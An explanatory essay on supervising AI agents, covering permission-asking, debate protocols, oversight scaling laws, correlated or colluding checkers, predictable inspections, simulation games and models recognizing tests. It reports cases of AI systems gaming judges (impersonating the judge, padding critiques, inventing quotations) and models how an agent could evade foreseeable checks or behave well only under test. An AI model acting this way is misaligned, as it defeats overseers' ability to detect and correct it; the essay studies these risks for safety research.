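With a broken bracket, the grasp is worth 0.7 × (−1,000) + 0.2 × (−700) = −840 on average. With a sound one, it is worth 0.8 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 = +430. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance the bracket is broken, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 from the grasp and would allow it.

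In this case, the bracket is broken and the robot knows it. Asking a question lowers the payoff by 100, while overseeing doesn't lower it. If the operator doesn't treat a question as evidence about the bracket, she will still expect +49 and trust the robot. Asking would then lower the payoff without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask and carries out a grasp it knows is worth −840 on average.

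Now suppose both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is broken. When it asks, the operator learns that the bracket is broken and stops the grasp. Her expected payoff before anyone inspects the shelf rises from 49 to 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 100 = 271, a gain of 222. But the robot isn't sure what type of operator it has. Tong gives a 50% chance to another type, who would want the grasp to go ahead even with a broken bracket. The questions are useless to her and lower her payoff by 30 on average. The average gain over both types is (222 − 30)/2 = 96, which already includes the loss from asking.

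Let *b* be the chance that the operator would want to stop a dangerous grasp, and *q* the probability she assigns to the bracket being broken. When the bracket is broken, a credible question is worthwhile if 840*b* is more than 100, which means *b* is above about 0.12. The value of *q* doesn't matter, because she learns from the question that the bracket is broken. An operator who ignores this information oversees only if the grasp looks bad on her own estimate, which requires *q* above 430/1,270, or about 0.34.

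If *b* is above 0.12 and *q* is at most 0.34, the team could prevent the harm but doesn't. Tong calls this region a slab of avoidable harm. A more reliable robot moves the operator further into this region. If she thinks only 5% of brackets are broken, she expects about 367 from each grasp and has even less reason to look. The harm is then rarer, but a credible question would still be worth 320 on average whenever a bracket is broken.

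A person who hears a robot ask for permission for the first time would probably suspect that something was wrong. Tong's case is more convincing where questions are routine. If the robot asks about every grasp, a question leaves *q* at 30%, and the operator correctly concludes that she has learned nothing. Requiring an agent to ask about everything can therefore make its questions uninformative, and answering them also takes reviewers' time.

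### How the supervisor learns over repeated rounds

If the same bracket stays broken over many rounds and the robot keeps proposing the same grasp, the operator may learn from the results that the bracket is broken. In Tong's example, one round is enough for her to start overseeing. If a stack topples or an item drops, she knows that the bracket is broken, because neither happens with a sound one. Even a normal pick is twice as likely with a broken bracket, so it raises her estimate of the chance that the bracket is broken from 30% to 46%, above the 34% at which she starts to oversee.

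She learns more slowly if the results provide less evidence about the bracket. Tong shows that the average number of rounds is at least *L*/η, and close to *L*/η when *L* is large. *L* is the log-odds distance between her starting estimate and the threshold, and η is the average evidence per round.

Suppose the average payoffs are the same, but a grasp either succeeds, for +1,700, or causes an accident, for −11,000. Accidents happen 20% of the time with a broken bracket and 10% of the time with a sound one. If her starting estimate is 5%, Tong's bounds give an average of 51 to 67 rounds before she begins to oversee, and the expected loss in each of those rounds is 840. If the harm never becomes visible, as with the faked video in the SmartVault, η is zero and she never learns.

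The robot can speed this up by asking even though it expects her to ignore the first question. Tong assumes that a question doesn't affect her decision about whether to oversee until the next round. The first dangerous grasp therefore still goes ahead, at an average cost of 940, including the cost of asking. From the second round on, she stops the robot every time it asks.

This is better than never asking if *b* is above 0.12/γ. The discount factor matters because the drawback of asking the first question is immediate, while the harm it prevents would come later. With *b* = 0.5, asking is worthwhile as long as γ is above about 0.24, so only a robot that gives very little weight to later rounds wouldn't ask. Tong doesn't work out the best combination of asking and waiting to learn from results. An operator who took the question into account in the same round would also avoid the first loss,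 which matters most if that loss is a disaster.

### What survives when the agent's goals differ

All these arguments assume that the agent's goals match its supervisor's, or nearly do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume no inherent conflict between the two. Garber and colleagues give both sides the same payoff, as does Tong. Overman and Bayati allow more general payoffs but mostly use a shared reward.

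An agent may still choose to defer when its interests differ somewhat from the engineer's. Suppose the shop's agent gets a bonus of *k* whenever its change goes live, on top of the change's value to the shop. If the engineer would refuse the change, the agent avoids a harm of 40 by waiting but loses the bonus, so it still waits as long as *k* is below 40, four times the value of a good change. If it gives the shop's interests a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the limit falls to 40*w*. An agent that doesn't care about the shop at all (*w* = 0) never gains by waiting, because her refusal prevents no harm that matters to it.

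This limit is less reliable when the agent searches widely. The bonus and the harm may vary from plan to plan, so an agent that compares thousands of plans is more likely to find one with a large bonus relative to the harm. It will then carry out that plan without asking.

Overman and Bayati prove two bounds for an agent and a supervisor whose goals differ somewhat. First, if their values differ by at most δ under every choice of policies, and the agent gains more than 2δ by playing instead of asking, then the supervisor gains too. Second, suppose each player's reward is a shared part plus a private part of size at most κ per step. If playing instead of asking doesn't lower the agent's value, it lowers the supervisor's by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

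The second bound becomes weak over long periods. With γ = 0.99 and small private interests of 0.1 per step, she could lose up to 40, close to the grid experiment's penalty of 50 for entering lava. Actual losses can be far smaller. In a version of that experiment where the two players had different private costs, they still learned to avoid every violation. Both bounds also depend on the largest possible disagreement, which a designer may miss by comparing the agent's goals with the supervisor's only on ordinary plans.

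In Tong's warehouse, a conflict of interest also makes the robot's silence hard to interpret. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of *k* for every completed pick. If the bracket is broken and there is a 50% chance that the operator would stop the grasp, asking a credible question is worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 − 0.5*k* = 320 − 0.5*k* to the robot. It asks if the bonus is below 640 and stays silent if the bonus is higher. An operator who doesn't know the bonus can't tell whether a silent robot has found a sound bracket or is staying silent to earn the bonus, so she also needs some checks that don't depend on the robot asking.

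## The case for using AI systems to check other AI systems

An operator who can't count on the robot to ask needs checks of her own, but one person can do only a limited number. An AI checker can work about as fast as the agent. It could read all 600 of the shop's daily changes, or try each one on as many simulated phones as the agent did. But then the engineer has to trust the checker, whose work is as hard for her to follow as the agent's. One proposed solution is to have two AI systems argue against each other while she judges only a small part of the dispute.

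### Debate as a game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AI systems debating where a traveler should go on vacation. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle this last point, not compare beaches or climates, because each side has already picked what it considers its best argument.

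In a larger example with invented numbers, the shop's agent runs its change on 1,048,576 simulated orders and reports 40 failures. A critic runs the same orders and finds 41. The agent must then state how many orders failed in each half of the list, and the two counts must add up to 40. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and the critic picks a wrong one. The agent splits that half again, and so on. After 20 choices a single order is left, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, and the engineer only has to check whether that one failed. An honest agent passes this check because every count it gives is correct.

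The judge examines one path through a tree with over a million endpoints, and an agent that expects a capable critic gains nothing by lying. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat it as a hypothesis to test in each setting.

"AI safety via debate" proposes debate mainly as a training method. Once training has made a system honest, it can answer or act without a debate. People also don't have to judge every training debate, because a model trained to predict their verdicts can judge most of them. Human speed then limits how many verdicts that model learns from, but not how fast the agent works.

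### What debate can achieve in theory

In their main theoretical result, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one system supplies an answer with a proof, such a judge can settle questions in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check. They show that a debate with polynomially many turns can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in the board game Go with a limit on the number of turns.

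The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge makes no mistakes on the final point. The evidence shown to the judge must also be genuine, so the owner of the SmartVault can't settle a debate by looking at a video that the planner may have faked. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. In their much smaller experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier, and with six pixels the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

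*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) weakens the assumption about computing power. In its protocols, an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For the shop, they would have to explain fully why every piece of the code works.

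### Flaws that neither side can find

The critic in the example knew which half of the list to pick. Suppose instead that it knows from the bank balance that one more order failed than the agent reported, but has no practical way to find out which order. It then has to guess which half to pick 20 times, and if only one half is wrong each time, it reaches the bad order in about one debate in a million. The agent therefore wins almost every time with a claim that both sides know is false, even if it doesn't know where the error is either.

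This is an obfuscated argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats it as the main way debate could fail, and calls for a proof that the chosen protocol works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) says the problem arose naturally in experiments that Barnes described in 2020. The judge can't simply reject arguments with many parts, because honest arguments about complicated proposals have many parts too.

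A dishonest debater may also win just by taking up time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes misleading arguments that sound plausible but take a long time to refute. If the judge runs out of patience before the refutation is complete, she goes with her first impression. Debate also does badly when one side needs a much more complex argument than the other, which may happen when that side has to show that every condition on a long list holds.

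### Making the prover find the error

Prover-estimator debate shifts the task of finding a flaw to the prover. The prover splits its claim into parts, and the estimator gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one of these and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If neither side can find an error in the probabilities, the estimator wins.

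As a simplified example, suppose that a claim has 100 parts, all of them necessary, and that one is false but nobody knows which. The estimator gives each part a 99% probability of being true. The prover could bet that a particular part is true, winning 1 if it is and losing 99 if it isn't. These odds are fair at 99%, so its average gain is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0. Hiding the flaw no longer helps, since the prover can't beat the estimates without knowing where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can always find suitable probabilities with not much more computation than the prover uses.

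But an honest prover has the same difficulty if all 100 parts are true. Each estimate is then off by only one percentage point, which is too little to expose, yet together the estimates still allow the whole claim to be false. The protocol therefore works for true claims only if the prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts.

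Suppose the claim needs only 50 of its 100 parts to be true, and all of them are. To rate the claim as more likely false than true, the estimator would have to lower the parts' average probability below 75%. The prover could then pick a part with a low probability and show that it is true.

The protocol needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe. If every available argument for a true claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim, but an honest estimator can still defeat false claims. The guarantee against false claims holds on average over many questions, and it assumes that the prover commits to its strategy first and the estimator adapts to it. The definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected the error, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

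*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The prover states which parts of the argument are true, and the critic either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors or disputes one part. In the paper's example, a claim holds if most published papers support it, and the prover reports that two-thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers are wrongly counted as support, so a critic that picks at random among the alleged supporters has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a false one. If the prover instead reports only 50 supporting papers out of 99, one error would overturn the result, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. The critic can then win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive to errors.

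The researchers measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is 4 for the two-thirds majority. If its probabilities are chosen suitably, a random challenge has at least a 1/ρ chance of finding a false part at each level, and so at least a 1/ρᵈ chance over *d* levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that minimum is 1/64, so about 290 debates are enough to catch a false claim 99% of the time. The full tree could have nearly a million endpoints (99³).

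Honesty is then the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question. But a protocol that can learn about human judgment only by asking for verdicts provably needs on the order of ρᵈ of them.

This matters for the shop because a single error overturns the claim that "nothing customers need is missing". If the claim covers 50 features, ρ is 50, and about 228 random challenges would find a missing feature 99% of the time. An AI critic could feasibly make that many, but checking a claim that a million orders all went through would take millions of challenges.

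### How success depends on the capability gap

A checker doesn't have to be as capable as the agent, but it probably can't be arbitrarily weak. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how much the difference matters. They use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which only the difference between two players' ratings counts. If the checker has rating *G* and the system trying to get past it has rating *H*, the checker wins with probability

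1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A checker with the same rating as the system it checks wins 50% of the time. A checker rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9.1% of the time.

Each model has a general rating, taken from a public ranking of chatbots, and separate ratings as a checker and as an evader in a particular game. Engels and colleagues assume that skill in a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general capability, then levels off. A 400-point gap in general ratings can therefore correspond to a larger or smaller gap in game ratings.

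"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" used four games. Mafia is a party game in which a group tries to identify a hidden opponent. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a fault planted in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to contain an AI system in a role-played scenario.

They also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one, and so on. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes each gap smaller but creates more opportunities to fail. The table applies their formula to an invented case with a 400-point gap in general capability, where skill in the game rises point for point with general capability.

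| Steps | Game that favors neither role | Game that favors the checker by 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

Nesting helps in this example only when the game already favors the checker. With the best number of steps for each game, Engels and colleagues estimate these success rates at a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Estimated success |
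|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than it is because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

The rates generally fall further as the overseen system gets stronger. The first trusted checker stays the same, so the chain must either cover a larger gap at each step or add more steps, each of which can fail. The rates fall even in games where checkers gain more from extra capability than evaders do. In Backdoor Code, evaders gain more because stronger models more often planted a fault that worked. Reviewers found these working faults no harder to spot than those planted by weaker models.

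These figures are extrapolated from simple games in which researchers told models to behave deceptively. They also depend on the linear trends continuing and on failures at different steps being independent. They are better evidence about which game designs favor the checker than about the chance of controlling a real agent.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

Nobody can yet test people against systems far beyond human ability, so experiments use substitutes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains why these are imperfect. Hiding information from a human judge doesn't weaken her reasoning, and a weaker AI judge may reason too poorly to follow the arguments. The judges in recent experiments have mostly been people working outside their field of expertise or weaker models.

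Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both human judges and weaker AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements in three turns of at most 100 words.

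Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, but the change wasn't statistically significant. The opposing arguments therefore seem to have mattered, though 57.6% is still close to the 50% expected from guessing. Groups did better when the researchers combined their members' votes and gave more weight to confident ones. Their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

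AI judges without any assigned belief started from much higher accuracy, and debate had mixed effects:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | no |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

The comparison with people is a little unfair, since a judge that is already right 85% of the time has less room to improve. When Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to start from a true or false belief, debate significantly improved two of the five commercial models. But a supervisor who wants checks at machine speed needs an AI judge, and the evidence that debate helps is weaker for AI judges than for people.

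Style can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or faulty logic. This moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers used only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so typical jargon may have less effect.

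Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. They tested five such pairs of models on programming and logic problems with known answers. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights correct and incorrect answers equally. In the other two, it made no difference.

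In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. One of the unsuccessful judges did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one, because it tended to accept the objection without checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a supervisor could test both conditions before relying on a critic. They also found that a single critique gave almost all the benefit, so checking can be fast and use little compute.

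### What happens when the systems learn to win

A judge that works well on ordinary answers may fail once a system has trained against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve math problems while a weaker, unchanging model judged its solutions. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

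The judge stayed reliable for much longer when a critic was trained alongside the solver. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a solver trained on the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between those two. The lasting accuracy may matter more than the higher peak, because a supervisor without true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

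The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every debate, whether or not it was right. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply partly compensated for the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, current debate training would by default teach systems to exploit the judge.

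### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Adding checkers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each checker misses 10% of harmful plans. If their misses are independent, three checkers together miss only 0.1% of harmful plans. But if all the checkers share a blind spot that covers 5% of harmful plans, and their other misses are independent, three checkers together miss about 5%, and a hundred do no better. A large search is likely to find this shared blind spot, just as it would a single checker's.

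*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for panels of AI judges that vote on whether an answer is correct. If *K* judges each err with probability ε, and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, the variance of the panel's error is proportional to

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (*K* − 1)*r*]/*K*

If the judges' errors are uncorrelated (*r* = 0), averaging five judges cuts the variance to a fifth of a single judge's. If the correlation is 0.8, averaging five judges leaves 84% of the variance, and averaging a thousand leaves 80%. The best panel of three in the study was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge.

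*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which a judge model called Jev Choice had been confidently wrong. In 82 of those cases, the median verdict of three large language models repeated the error. Some of these apparent errors could be mistakes in the reference answers, but treating such agreement as confirmation would still be risky.

Choosing models from different companies helps somewhat. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven AI judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven copies of one model didn't improve. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

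Models from different companies can have the same limits. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports that AI judges overlook shortcuts in solutions to science problems too hard for the judges themselves. Claude and Gemini also agreed closely about which solutions used a shortcut. A checker that isn't capable enough to understand a plan may therefore approve it, however fast the checker is, and checkers from other companies may approve it too.

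### Checkers with interests of their own

A capable checker may find a flaw and not report it. Debate is meant to prevent this by making the game between the AI systems zero-sum, much like rewarding an auditor for each error it catches. But the reward covers only the debate itself, and Engels and colleagues point out that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

Suppose a critic gains 1 from exposing a flaw and *k* from letting the agent's plan go ahead, perhaps because both are copies of one model with the same goal. The critic reports the flaw only if *k* is below 1. Several critics with separate interests would help, since one report is enough to alert the engineer. If each of five critics stays silent 30% of the time, all five are silent only 0.24% of the time if they decide independently, but 30% of the time if they are copies that always decide alike.

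Training can change what a critic tries to do. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, one model played both solver and critic, yet the critic learned to attack the solver's work. Even when the researchers told the model to mislead the judge in both roles, training with the weakened judge brought the solver's accuracy close to its usual peak. They call this a relatively mild test, because the bad intentions came from a written instruction and not from goals the model had learned.

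The engineer could raise the reward for exposing flaws until the checking system always gains more by reporting them than by staying silent. But a larger reward also gives the system more incentive to invent flaws, so she still needs a judge that can tell real objections from made-up ones.

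## Whether the agent can predict the supervisor, or the supervisor the agent

Much of the disagreement about supervision is over which side can predict the other. Random checks deter an agent only if it can't foresee them, and tests before release reveal little if it can recognize them. The critic that won debates by writing longer and longer critiques had in effect learned to predict its judge. An agent that plans by simulation could predict its supervisor too, if it had a good enough model of her. She may also be able to predict the agent, by running a copy of it before she lets it act.

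### Checks that the agent can foresee

Suppose the shop's engineer checks 20% of proposals on average, just enough to deter shortcuts at the earlier penalty of four times the gain. Suppose also that she checks more when she has time, and that the agent can tell her quiet hours from her busy ones. Half the proposals arrive in each. (The numbers are for illustration.)

| What the agent knows | Chance of a check | Average payoff from a shortcut | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
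|---|---|---|---|
| Only the average | 20% | 0 | 4 |
| She has a quiet hour | 35% | −0.75 | 1.9 |
| She has a busy hour | 5% | +0.75 | 19 |

The agent now complies in quiet hours and takes a shortcut every time in busy ones. The supervisor still checks 20% of proposals, but half of all proposals are now shortcuts. With her earlier payoffs, her average loss rises from 0.2 to 4.95. The agent now responds to the lowest checking rate it can recognize instead of the average rate. If it could foresee every check, that lowest rate would be zero, and no penalty would be large enough to deter it.

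*Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) describes a field experiment in which fish vendors adapted to inspections for illegal hake sales. Inspectors visited some markets more often than others, and followed a predictable schedule in only some of them. Hiding fish was about 3.5 times as common where visits were both frequent and predictable as under any other combination. The extra visits gave vendors more chances to learn the schedule.

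The remedy is to have a random device, like Maschler's roulette wheel, make the choice only after the agent has submitted its proposal. Even an agent with a perfect model of the engineer can then predict only the 20% probability.

An agent can sometimes predict checks even when the schedule is irregular. If the supervisor checks on one randomly chosen weekday each week, the agent can rule out another check that week after one on Monday, and can be sure of one on Friday if none has come by Thursday night. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) includes a scheduling problem that avoids this, with inspections every five days on average and gaps that roughly follow an exponential distribution. The chance of an inspection then doesn't depend on how many have already taken place. But anyone who sees the finished schedule can predict every inspection, so it is safer to choose the time of each check randomly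 at the last moment.

The same problem arises when outsiders assess AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a predictable schedule may give a company time to curate documents or influence its staff, and discusses unannounced, randomized spot checks as one alternative.

Checking at random times doesn't help with blind spots, because an agent that knows what the checks miss can get past them whenever they come.

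### Paying to learn the other player's move

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can pay to find out what the other will do. In their main example, Alice considers letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble split a profit of $50,000. If it defects, Bobble takes all $150,000. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sealed test environment and see whether it will cooperate.

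| | Bobble's AI cooperates | Bobble's AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates, then trusts it only if it cooperates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice expects Bobble, the AI, to defect, so she walks out and both get nothing. Simulation adds an equilibrium in which they usually cooperate. If Bobble defects with probability *d*, Alice's expected payoff is 25 − 125*d* from trusting him without simulating and 18 − 25*d* from simulating, so she is indifferent at *d* = 0.07. If Alice simulates with probability *s*, Bobble's expected payoff is 150(1 − *s*) from defecting and 25 from cooperating, so he is indifferent at *s* = 5/6. In this equilibrium, Alice's expected payoff is 16.25 and Bobble's is 25.

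As in the inspection game, each side's probability depends on the other's payoffs. If simulation costs $1,000 instead of $7,000, Alice still simulates five times in six, but the AI defects only 1% of the time. If it costs more than $20,000, she does better to walk out. The equilibrium without trust also still exists at $7,000, so simulation makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove a similar result for a class of games in which both players would gain if the simulated player could commit to a single action. Except in some games with ties, simulation that uses few enough resources then creates an equilibrium that is better for both. In other games, one or both players would prefer simulation to use a lot of resources.

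In a zero-sum game, only the player who simulates the other can benefit from the simulation. Suppose one player picks a number from 1 to 10 and the other guesses it, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Without simulation, the guesser loses 0.8 on average. If the guesser can simulate the other player without a penalty, the guesser wins every time. A supervisor whose checks the agent can foresee is in much the same position as the player who picks the number.

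The simulator can also be the one who loses. In the next game, the simulator chooses a row and the other player chooses a column. The simulator's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is always better for the column player, so without simulation the row player chooses down and gets 2. But if the row player will see the column player's choice before moving, the column player can commit to right. The row player's best reply is then up, which yields only 1.

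Simulation can leave both players worse off if their cooperation depends on a secret. For example, two partners can earn 100 each from a joint project, and one of them then locks up the profits with a four-letter password. The other doesn't try to steal the money because there are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess means jail. If simulation could easily reveal the password, the theft would be worthwhile, and the partner who sets the password would expect it and refuse to start the project.

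### When simulation reveals only the odds

These results assume that simulation reveals the AI's exact action, even if the AI chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that the simulator learns only the probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, simulating a robot that picks each move a third of the time would reveal only those odds, which wouldn't help the simulator choose a move.

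This kind of simulation can fail to create trust. In a new version of the game, Alice and Bob each gain 20 if Bob's robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Simulation costs 2. A robot that cooperates 99% of the time is still worth trusting, so Bob has no reason to offer 100%. He can lower the rate to 100/120, or 83.3%, at which Alice gains nothing on average by trusting the robot. But then Alice can't recover the cost of simulating, so she walks out as before.

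This changes if Alice can partially trust the robot without its knowing. Suppose partial trust brings Alice and Bob 10 each if the robot cooperates, while defection moves 25 from her to him. At a cooperation rate *r*, full trust is worth 120*r* − 100 to her and partial trust is worth 35*r* − 25, which are equal at *r* = 75/85, or about 88.2%. If Bob chose a lower rate, she would switch to partial trust and his payoff would fall from about 29 to 12.

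If the robot cooperates 88.2% of the time, full trust is worth 5.9 to Alice, enough to make simulation worthwhile. In equilibrium, Bob submits this robot 92% of the time and one that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially without simulating. Alice expects about 3.4 and Bob about 17, instead of nothing.

For the shop, partial trust might mean showing a change to only some customers. The agent must not know whether the supervisor has done this when it acts. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that if the agent sees the supervisor's choice first, learning the agent's odds can't make both players better off. Learning less about the agent can also help, because a randomly generated password then stays secret, which allows the joint project to go ahead.

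The distinction matters just as much when the agent simulates the engineer. She wants the agent to know her policy, because that makes her commitment credible, but not to be able to predict the next draw.

### Testing as simulation

A developer who tests an agent before release is also simulating it. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, consider an agent that faces 1,000 tests and, if it breaks no rules, 10,000 real uses. A bad agent that breaks the rules at a fixed rate of 1% would almost never pass all the tests. After a clean result, a developer who had thought good and bad agents equally likely would put the chance that the agent is bad at less than 1 in 20,000.

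But a bad agent may choose its rate with the tests in mind. Suppose it can't tell tests from real use, and gains 1 from each violation after release and nothing from anything else. With a violation rate *q*, it expects

(1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*q*

This is largest when *q* = 1/1,001. The agent then has about a 37% chance of passing and commits about ten violations. After a clean result, the developer should still think there is a 27% chance that the agent is bad. Doubling the number of tests leaves the chance of passing at about 37% but halves the violations to about five.

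Tests can therefore restrain a bad agent even when they don't expose it. If the agent values a compliant use at least a thousandth as much as a violation, its best strategy is never to break the rules. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) describes a similar effect, but adds that with several kinds of test, an agent may behave well in one kind of situation for a chance to misbehave in another.

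The table extends the example to agents that can recognize some situations with certainty.

| What the bad agent can recognize | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Violations in 10,000 real uses, if released |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 10 |
| 90% of tests | 37% | 100 |
| 2% of real uses | 100% | 200 |
| Every test and every real use | 100% | 10,000 |

An agent that recognizes 2% of real uses as real can violate the rules only when it is sure and comply the rest of the time, so more tests won't catch it. With 1,000 tests, this strategy is the agent's best if about one real use in 1,000 is unmistakably real. All these figures assume that the tests have no blind spots.

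### How well current models recognize tests

Current models can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked twelve models to classify records as one or the other. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple readings of internal activity also separated tests from real use in all six models it covers, with an AUROC above 0.7.

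How often a model recognizes a test depends heavily on how realistic the test is. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, had the company's GPT-5.2 classify its own records. It labeled 98.9–100% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The researchers also built tests from real conversations by having a new model write the next reply. On three measures of test awareness, the results for these tests were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use.

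The same method lets a developer forecast misbehavior and compare the forecast with what happens after release. When the rate of a type of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests based on deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, one forecast was 21 times too low, and overall the forecasts did no better than assuming nothing would change. Rare disasters are even harder to forecast, because a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

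Agents are harder to test this way because their tools depend on the outside world. Williams and colleagues had a model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original code and past tool results. Another model, given a real record and a simulated one, mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A model that recognizes a test may not change its behavior in response. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behavior. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims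 based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

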